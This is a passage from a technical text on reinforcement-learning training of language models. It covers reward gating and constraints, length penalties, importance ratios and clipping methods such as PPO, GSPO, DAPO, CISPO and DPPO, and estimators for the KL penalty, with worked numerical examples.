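Liu and colleagues found that gating the length reward worked better than reducing its weight. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the length limit, because keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. Gating the reward raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. It also raised the share of answers that exceeded the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, still well below the original model's 85.6%.

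Gates also help when developers want to grade the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) uses a judge to rank only the answers that a verifier has accepted. The method converts the ranks to scores between 0 and 1, subtracts the average score, and adds the result as a bonus or penalty to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. With three correct answers and no ties, the total rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, while a wrong answer still gets 0.

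They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, and tested it on five benchmarks. A judge model also checked whether the reasoning supported the final answer:

| Training reward | Correct answer | Correct answer with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Final answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Plus scores for each step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Plus a judge's score for each answer | 53.8% | 52.3% |
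| Plus a ranking of correct answers | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy by 4.6 points but barely increased the number of correct answers with consistent reasoning. The ranking improved both measures and needed less computation than judging each answer separately.

### Constraints

Sometimes a developer knows what level of a behaviour is acceptable but not what weight would achieve it. The developer can then maximise the reward *J_R* while keeping the average cost *J_C* below a limit *d*:

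$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The *multiplier* λ is a weight that training raises while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers once the policy is within it. Suppose correctness is the reward, a false statement has a penalty of 1, which is multiplied by λ, and the limit is 10%. The starting policy gives the false answer A half the time, which is 0.4 over the limit. If λ starts at 0 and increases by half of the excess, it becomes 0.2. A's total is then −0.2 and a refusal's is 0, so training now pushes the policy toward refusing instead of answering falsely.

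*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to training on human preferences, with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. A fixed limit has no meaning for ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Annotators therefore also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and an extra term in the loss pushed the cost of unsafe answers above zero and that of safe answers below it. People rated Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, as more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training.

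Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to meet the limit, but they required only the average to meet it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee more. Many very safe answers can therefore offset a few very harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method doesn't formally guarantee that even the average will meet the limit.

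GRPO's normalisation also interferes with the multipliers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that standardising the combined score multiplies each component's weight by that component's standard deviation and divides it by the total's. If half the answers succeed and 1% violate a constraint, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, so with equal weights the constraint has a fifth of the reward's influence. Changing one multiplier also changes the total's standard deviation, and therefore the effective weight of every other component. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each component before combining them, as GDPO does. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and mathematics, the trained policies kept closer to their constraint limits, with similar or better task performance. However, the update no longer exactly follows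 the original constrained objective.

### Flattening high rewards

A plain sum lets an excellent score on one quality make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reduce this effect by transforming each Bradley–Terry reward before adding:

$$u=\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *r*_ref is the reward of an answer that is good enough, so *u* is the log-probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to that one. If judgements of the different qualities are independent, the sum is the log-probability that the answer is good enough on all of them.

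Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum. After the transform, the probabilities of beating the reference on both qualities are 0.81 and 0.45, and with a KL penalty of strength 1 the best policy favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. The transform also reduces the incentive to improve answers that are already good. Going from 99% to 99.9% on one quality multiplies an answer's probability by 10 with raw rewards, but only by 1.01 with transformed ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, transformed rewards gave higher win rates than raw ones at every distance from the starting model.

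A later comparison was less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO on a single learned reward and compared the results with a supervised model, using another model as the judge:

| Reward used in training | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
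| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, σ(*r* − *r*_ref) | 70.8% |

Both sigmoid versions flatten high rewards, but only the plain sigmoid also flattens low ones. At 3 points below the reference, an extra point of raw reward adds about 0.95 under the log-sigmoid and 0.05 under the sigmoid, which can't fall below 0. Fu and colleagues argue that large positive or negative rewards make the value network hard to train. In line with this, the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no value network. It also made little difference to Qwen3-4B, whose training was already stable, and did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit was to keep performance high for longer, which made the choice of when to stop training matter less.

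### Length penalties

Length is the most common second score for reasoning models, because every extra token costs time and money. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token:

$$r=r_{\text{correct}}-\lambda\,|y|$$

Suppose λ is 0.1 per thousand tokens, and a group contains correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. The totals are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1, with an average of 0.45. The longest correct answer scores below average, so training makes it less likely, even if the policy needed those tokens to answer correctly.

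If the policy never solves a problem, the rewards for its answers differ only because of the length penalty. For four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 8,000 and 8,000 tokens, GRPO gives the shortest an advantage of +1.15 and each of the two longest −0.99. Reducing the penalty weight λ doesn't help, because λ cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training on the hardest problems therefore pushes the policy toward shorter attempts. Applying the length penalty only to correct answers removes this effect, but still penalizes long correct answers.

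Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, adapt both the target length and the penalty to each problem. They assume that the lengths of all answers, and of the correct ones, follow bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If σ₁ is larger, accuracy peaks at

$$\ell^*=\mu_2-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2-1}$$

If all answers average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the target is about 3,700. The penalty applies only to correct answers longer than the target, and λ is as large as possible without giving any correct answer a negative advantage.

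In the group with three correct answers, the lengths of the correct answers vary more than the lengths of all the answers, so the formula doesn't apply and the method falls back on the shortest length, 1,000 tokens. The rewards become 1, 0.95, 0.65 and 0, with an average of 0.65. The 8,000-token answer has an advantage of zero, so training favours the shorter correct answers without discouraging the long one. The fallback is crude, though, since the correct answers in this group are longer than average. If every answer is correct, λ is zero, so training doesn't encourage brevity on problems that the policy always solves.

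The next table shows averages over MATH-500, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. ShorterBetter, an earlier method, uses the shortest correct answer in each group as its target:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7% | 9,980 |
| ShorterBetter | 52.3% | 2,327 |
| SmartThinker with a fixed λ | 57.5% | 3,644 |
| ThinkPrune-4k | 61.0% | 4,802 |
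| SmartThinker | 61.9% | 5,169 |

The adaptive λ recovered the accuracy that the fixed one had lost, but it produced longer answers. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, SmartThinker cut the average answer from 13,040 tokens to 7,747 while accuracy went from 88.5% to 89.0%. Accuracy also held steady on four other benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming, as answers got shorter. The reductions in length are large and consistent, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, each attempted four times, so the smallest model's rise from 24.2% to 25.0% is one more correct answer in 120 attempts.

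## Updating on answers from an older version of the model

The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's answers, but generating answers is often the slowest part of training. Reasoning models can generate 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and if the training program waits for a full batch, most of the hardware sits idle until the longest answer is finished. Developers therefore accept answers from a slightly older policy. They can take several gradient steps on each batch, so that only the first step uses answers from the current policy. Lambert gives one to four steps as common practice, while *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a system that takes 16. They can also generate and train at the same time on separate processors. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 GPUs to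 generate answers and 16 to train on them, and let the trained policy get up to eight steps ahead of the one generating the answers.

### The importance ratio

The *importance ratio* ρ corrects for the age of the answers. It is an answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and it turns an average over old answers into an average over new ones:

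$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho(y)\,f(y)\big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose one large step in the worked example raises the probability of B, the correct answer, from 0.300 to 0.564, and lowers A to 0.283 and C to 0.153. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.88 for B, 0.57 for A and 0.76 for C. B makes up 30% of the old samples, but weighting each one by 1.88 gives the current pass rate, 0.564.

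Without the ratios, and with a baseline of 0.3, the average update from old samples is still (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06), the gradient from before the step. The ratios change it to the correct value, (−0.16, 0.25, −0.09). The error from leaving them out grows as the policy moves further from the old one. If B reaches a probability of 0.98, the true gradient on its logit is 0.02, but the uncorrected one is still 0.21, so training keeps raising B's logit at the same rate when it should have almost stopped.

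The correction is exact only on average. An answer whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1 has a ratio of 100, and a single such sample can dominate a batch.

### PPO's clipped objective

PPO limits the effect of large ratios. For each token, with ratio ρ and advantage *A* (how much better the answer did than expected), it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

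The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is usually 0.2. The gradient of ρ*A* is ρ*A*∇log π, the policy gradient with the importance ratio as an extra weight. Once the clipped term is the smaller one, the objective is a constant and the gradient is zero:

| Ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7, gradient | −0.8, no gradient |
| 1.1 | 1.1, gradient | −1.1, gradient |
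| 1.3 | 1.2, no gradient | −1.3, gradient |

A ratio of 1.3 means that the token has become 30% more likely since the policy generated the answer. If the advantage is +1, the probability has already risen far enough, so PPO stops raising it. If the advantage is −1, the token should have become less likely, so the gradient lowers its probability.

On the first step after generation, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect if developers take only one step per batch. With more steps, a ratio can still move outside the clipping range. Clipping removes a token's own gradient, but tokens share parameters, so the gradients of other tokens can push its ratio further out.

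### Long answers and GSPO

The exact ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and if each has a ratio of 0.99, it is about 0.00004. Weights this extreme are useless, so PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio alone. That ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of the text before it, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for one such token-level ratio.

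Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on the resulting error. They measure how far two next-token distributions are apart by their *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If *D* is the largest total variation at any point, answers have at most *T* tokens and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the true improvement can fall short of the token-level estimate by at most

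$$2\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

For 1,000 tokens and *D* = 0.001, the possible shortfall is 2, so the guarantee is useless when rewards are 0 or 1. With *D* = 0.0001, the possible shortfall is 0.02. Longer answers require smaller steps for the estimate to be reliable.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which the Qwen team introduced in July 2025, uses one ratio for the whole answer but takes the geometric mean over its tokens:

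$$\rho_{\text{GSPO}}(y)=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

For the answer with 1,000 token ratios of 1.01, the geometric mean that GSPO uses is 1.01, while the product is about 21,000. GSPO then applies PPO's clipping to the answer as a whole, with much narrower limits, by default 0.9997 and 1.0004. For a 1,000-token answer at the upper limit, the product of the token ratios is 1.49. The example's mean of 1.01 is far above 1.0004, so if the answer's advantage is positive, none of its tokens contributes to the gradient.

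The Qwen team found that GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet models trained with it improved more for the same amount of computation. The advantage was greatest in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks to process each token. A small update can change which sub-networks process a token, making the token's probability jump. With GRPO, the team had to record the original routes and reuse them when computing ratios, while GSPO trained stably without this.

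The geometric mean works better as a measure of how far the policy has drifted, though, because it is not a valid importance weight when 1.01 is so far from the true ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading with an experiment on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Removing the weights from GSPO but keeping the clipping left the learning curves almost unchanged. The clipping limits are so narrow that most unclipped answers have weights very close to 1 anyway.

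### Rare tokens, DAPO and CISPO

A limit on the ratio restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* reports that training with this limit quickly made the sampled answers to some prompts nearly identical, which leaves little to compare within a group. Its method, also called DAPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8. The difference compounds over batches. If a token that starts at 0.01 rises as far as the limit allows on every batch, it needs 20 batches to reach a probability of 0.38 under the old limit and 15 under the new one.

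On the AIME 2024 competition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30% with plain GRPO and 50% with all of DAPO's changes. The higher limit raised the score by only 2 points, from 36% to 38%. The largest gain, 8 points, came from replacing prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong.

DAPO leaves the lower limit unchanged on the grounds that a wider one would push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. Qi and colleagues tested this by removing the limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, and found that removing both worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept answers varied but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the answers later lost their variety and performance dropped.

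CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), keeps a gradient for every token and limits only its weight:

$$\text{update}\;\propto\;\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\min(\rho_t,\,c)\big]\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

As before, sg marks a quantity that the optimiser treats as constant. A token with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +1 has no gradient in PPO but a weight of 1.3 in CISPO. If its ratio were 10 and the cap *c* were 2, its weight would be 2. The cap biases the gradient slightly but prevents one token from dominating it. In MiniMax's test on the same 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half the steps.

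Lambert lists the following default settings:

| Method | Ratio computed for | Limits | Effect outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Each token | 0.8 to 1.2 | No gradient for moving further away |
| DAPO | Each token | 0.8 to 1.28 | No gradient for moving further away |
| GSPO | Each answer | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | No gradient for moving further away |
| CISPO | Each token | At most 2 | The weight stays at 2 |

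CISPO therefore controls the size of each contribution, but it has no mechanism for stopping a token that has already moved a long way.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Even answers from the current policy can be slightly off-policy. Developers generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a different program, such as FSDP. The two programs round differently and perform calculations in a different order, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows this difference for each token in a sentence from Qwen3-8B, with identical parameters in both programs.

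The differences can make a training run fail. In *MiniMax-M1*, the two programs' probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9, and the reward did not increase. The developers traced most of the error to the model's output layer. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward then increased.

Where a mismatch remains, developers can correct for it with a second ratio. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits the full importance ratio into two factors:

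$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{change in parameters}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}^{\text{old}}}}_{\text{change of software}}$$

PPO's clipping applies to the first factor. *Truncated importance sampling* uses the second factor as a weight on the token's loss, but caps it at a constant, often 2. If the generating software assigned a token a probability of 0.02 and the training software assigns it 0.05, the ratio is 2.5 and the weight is 2. Ratios below 1 stay as they are. A stricter method discards the token if the ratio falls outside a range such as 0.5 to 5.

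A newer correction, *score centering*, deals with a bias that appears even when every answer has the same advantage. Suppose the generating software gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, while the training software gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If every answer has an advantage of 1, the average update should be zero, because a constant baseline has no average effect. But the average of ∇log π over the generated answers is (0.05, −0.05, 0), so training raises A's probability and lowers B's, moving the trained policy towards the generating software's probabilities. If every advantage were −1, training would move the policy away from them.

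Subtracting the group's average reward removes this effect for the first token but not for later ones, because the text so far may already have made success more or less likely. Score centering subtracts the average of ∇log π at every token. Computing that average exactly requires the generating software's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so programs record only those of the most likely tokens and estimate the rest. Lambert writes that many leading laboratories have quietly reported using the method. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) combines it with truncated weights.

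### A comparison with 400,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues compared many of these choices at a scale that few researchers can afford. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held out 1,000 of them, and measured the pass rate on these every 100 steps. To each run they fitted a curve relating the pass rate *R* to the amount of computation *C*:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{half}}/C)^{s}}$$

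Here *R*₀ is the initial pass rate, *R*_max is the ceiling the run approaches, *C*_half is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and a larger *s* means a steeper rise. Separating the ceiling from the speed matters because a method that leads early can end up with a lower pass rate. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

In the first round of experiments, CISPO and GSPO reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. Computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The researchers then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In these runs, replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss slowed training (*s* fell from 2.01 to 1.77) but left the ceiling about the same. The 32-bit output layer also made little difference to this model, though it still helped a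 larger mixture-of-experts model. The early gaps therefore overstate the effect of the loss alone, and some of DAPO's disadvantage probably came from numerical errors that other parts of the recipe reduced.

The losses differed more in how easy they were to use. Changing DAPO's upper limit changed the highest performance the model could reach, so more training couldn't make up for a poor setting. CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO worked poorly with limits of the size its inventors recommended and well with limits about ten times wider. But several GSPO runs suddenly got worse partway through, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not the larger one.

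Khatri and colleagues also compared two ways of using older answers. In one, the system generates a large batch and then takes eight steps on it. In the other, called PipelineRL, generation never stops, and the generating processors switch to the new parameters after every step, even in the middle of an answer. Both reached similar ceilings, but PipelineRL did so with much less computation. Letting training run four or eight steps ahead made no difference. The final recipe remained stable for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

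### Limiting the divergence directly

Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio ρ is the wrong quantity to limit. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, which is within PPO's limits, although 19% of the probability has moved. PPO is meant to keep the new policy close to the old one. The total variation distance between them is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO in effect estimates this average from one sampled token, which is very noisy when the vocabulary is large.

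Their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), keeps the direction rule from PPO and changes the test. It removes a token's gradient only if the update would move the token further away and the divergence already exceeds a limit δ. The simplest version treats all other tokens as one, so that the total variation is just the change in the sampled token's probability:

$$D=\big|\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big|$$

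With δ = 0.1, the probability of the rare token above can keep rising, but the probability of the common one can't keep falling. A more detailed version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time. A sound method should eventually reach 100% accuracy on these problems, and DPPO came close. CISPO and an uncapped version of it collapsed after the gap between the generating and training software steadily widened. Capping the weights hastened the collapse, perhaps because rare tokens have the most variable ratios and so lose the most weight.

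This is hard to reconcile with Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL training, which also used CISPO and stayed stable for 100,000 GPU-hours. But Qi and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small set of problems, while ScaleRL had far more problems and dropped those that the policy had mastered. ScaleRL's 32-bit output layer also reduces the mismatch that preceded the collapses. Truncated weights seem to be safe when the two programs agree closely, but risky as the only safeguard when they don't.

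Very few updates caused the instability. Qi and colleagues took the unstable uncapped method and blocked only those updates that had a negative advantage and had already lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5% of the total, stabilised training. Raising the threshold to 0.8 blocked too few updates to stabilise it.

Stability also depended on which old probabilities the limit was measured from. Many programs recompute these probabilities with the training software, so that clipping applies only to changes in the parameters. When DPPO used the recomputed probabilities, training collapsed too. Training stayed stable when DPPO used the original probabilities from the generating software, and skipping the recomputation can reduce the computation needed for training by about 25%.

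In five larger experiments on mathematics, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO with DAPO's wider limit. It also raised a learned preference reward faster in two experiments with chat models.

Later papers have proposed changes. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) objects that DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy further from the old one, even though the limit applies to the whole distribution. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises total variation because its resistance to further movement doesn't grow as the policy moves away. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces the cut-off with a penalty on the variance of the ratios, so a token's gradient doesn't suddenly drop to zero at a limit.

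## Penalising distance from the starting model

The limits in PPO, GSPO and DPPO apply to the distance from the policy that generated the latest answers. That policy changes from batch to batch, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. To limit the total, developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model, which stays fixed:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

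Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in training on human preferences as of 2026. Much training on verifiable answers now leaves it out.

### The best policy under the penalty

Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they fit into one sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

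The last sum looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, turns them into a distribution π\*:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*Z* doesn't depend on π, and the remaining divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled, a standard result that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves in the same way. (DPO uses this formula to train without a separate reward model.)

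With a reward of 1 for B and 0 for the other answers, the best policies in the worked example are:

| | A (fluent, wrong) | B (correct) | C (refusal) | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.00003 | 1.20 |

Multiplying an answer's probability by exp(*r*/β) is the same as adding *r*/β to its logit, so β = 1 gives the policy from the first section in which B's logit rose by 1. A and C have equal rewards, so A stays two and a half times as probable as C at every β. At β = 1, a policy that always gives B has an objective of 1 − 1.20 = −0.20, lower than the untrained model's 0.30.

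The penalty also limits how much the model can improve on a hard prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exp(1/β). For β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, so a pass rate of 1% can rise only to 6.9%. For β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, so the penalty is no obstacle unless correct answers are extremely rare. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every other answer keeps some probability.

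### Updating on evidence

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the starting model as a prior belief about answers, exp(*r*/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π\* as the updated belief. In the example, the prior odds of B are 3 to 7. With β = 1, the evidence multiplies these odds by 2.72, which raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.54. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

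On this reading, training is *variational inference*, a search for the policy closest to a target distribution that one can't sample from directly. Korbak and colleagues point out that choosing the target and approximating it are separate problems, and either can go wrong. They mention filtering as another way to approximate a target. For β = 1, one could draw answers from the starting model, keep every B, and keep each A or C with probability 1/2.72. The kept answers would follow π\* exactly, without any training.

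Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. The mathematics is sound, but calling the reward "evidence" is partly a metaphor, since nothing in the data determines the penalty's weight, β. They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings. Their account also doesn't explain an earlier finding that reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence during training.

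The penalty doesn't guarantee varied answers either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the target distribution is often concentrated on few answers, so even a perfect optimiser would lose diversity. One cause is a small β. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's probability relative to a rival's by about 22,000. Another cause is equal rewards, which preserve the starting model's preferences. If two correct solutions start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.003, the first stays a hundred times as common whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all high-reward regions, and report better diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse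 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective, and divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability.

### Three estimates of the divergence

Training programs estimate the divergence from samples, as they do the policy gradient. The three common estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, use the ratio δ = π_ref(*y*)/π(*y*):

$$k_1=-\log\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\log\delta$$

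If the policy has reached the optimum for β = 1, the true divergence is 0.122, and the estimates from a single answer are:

| | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ | −0.416 | 0.584 | −0.416 | 0.122 | 0.50 |
| *k*₂ | 0.086 | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0.04 |
| *k*₃ | 0.100 | 0.142 | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.02 |

*k*₁ is right on average but noisy, and it is often negative, although a divergence never is. *k*₂ is less noisy but slightly biased. *k*₃, which GRPO uses, seems to be the best of the three, because δ − 1 averages to zero and cancels most of the noise. But its advantage depends on the two distributions being close. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the estimators on two bell curves of very different widths, with a true divergence of 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, *k*₁ averaged between 1.126 and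 1.135, while *k*₃ averaged between 0.66 and 0.98.

### In the loss or in the reward

A good estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily have a good gradient. The policy affects the average of *k* in two ways, through the formula for *k* and through the choice of which answers to sample, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]$$

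Programs that add *k* to the loss and differentiate it compute only the first part, while those that subtract β*k* from the reward as a constant compute only the second.

For *k*₁, the first part is the average of ∇log π, which is zero for the same reason that a constant baseline has no average effect. As a loss term, *k*₁ therefore adds noise and no penalty at all. The second part must then be the whole gradient, so subtracting *k*₁ from the reward is correct:

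$$r'(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

PPO and RLOO usually apply the penalty this way. Differentiating *k*₂ gives the same gradient, *k*₁∇log π, so *k*₂ has an unbiased gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence.

Differentiating *k*₃ gives (1 − δ)∇log π. The 1 again averages to zero, which leaves

$$-\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

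This is the gradient of the forward KL, which takes the starting model as its first argument, and it is the same as in distillation with the starting model as the teacher. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this effect incidental. Multiplying the δ − 1 in *k*₃ by any constant leaves the estimate of the divergence unbiased but changes the strength of the penalty by the same constant.

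The next table shows the expected gradient on B's logit when the policy is near the starting model, at (0.33, 0.54, 0.13), and far from it, at (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). A positive gradient means the penalty lowers B's logit, back towards its value in the starting model.

| Use of the estimate | Gradient obtained | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ in the reward, or *k*₂ in the loss | Reverse KL, as intended | 0.25 | 0.09 |
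| *k*₃ in the loss | Forward KL | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| *k*₁ in the loss | Zero | 0 | 0 |
| *k*₃ in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | 0.01 | −0.59 |

The last row shows a penalty that pushes the policy away from the starting model. At the far policy, *k*₃ is 45 for answer A, because A has become much rarer than it was under the starting model. Subtracting this from A's reward makes A even rarer.

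Using *k*₃ in the loss also changes the optimum. Tang and Munos give it as βπ_ref(*y*)/(λ − *r*(*y*)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, B's probability becomes 0.55 instead of 0.54 at β = 1, and 0.71 instead of 0.76 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it is 0.93 instead of 0.9999, so the policy fails to give the correct answer about 7% of the time instead of once in 9,000 attempts.

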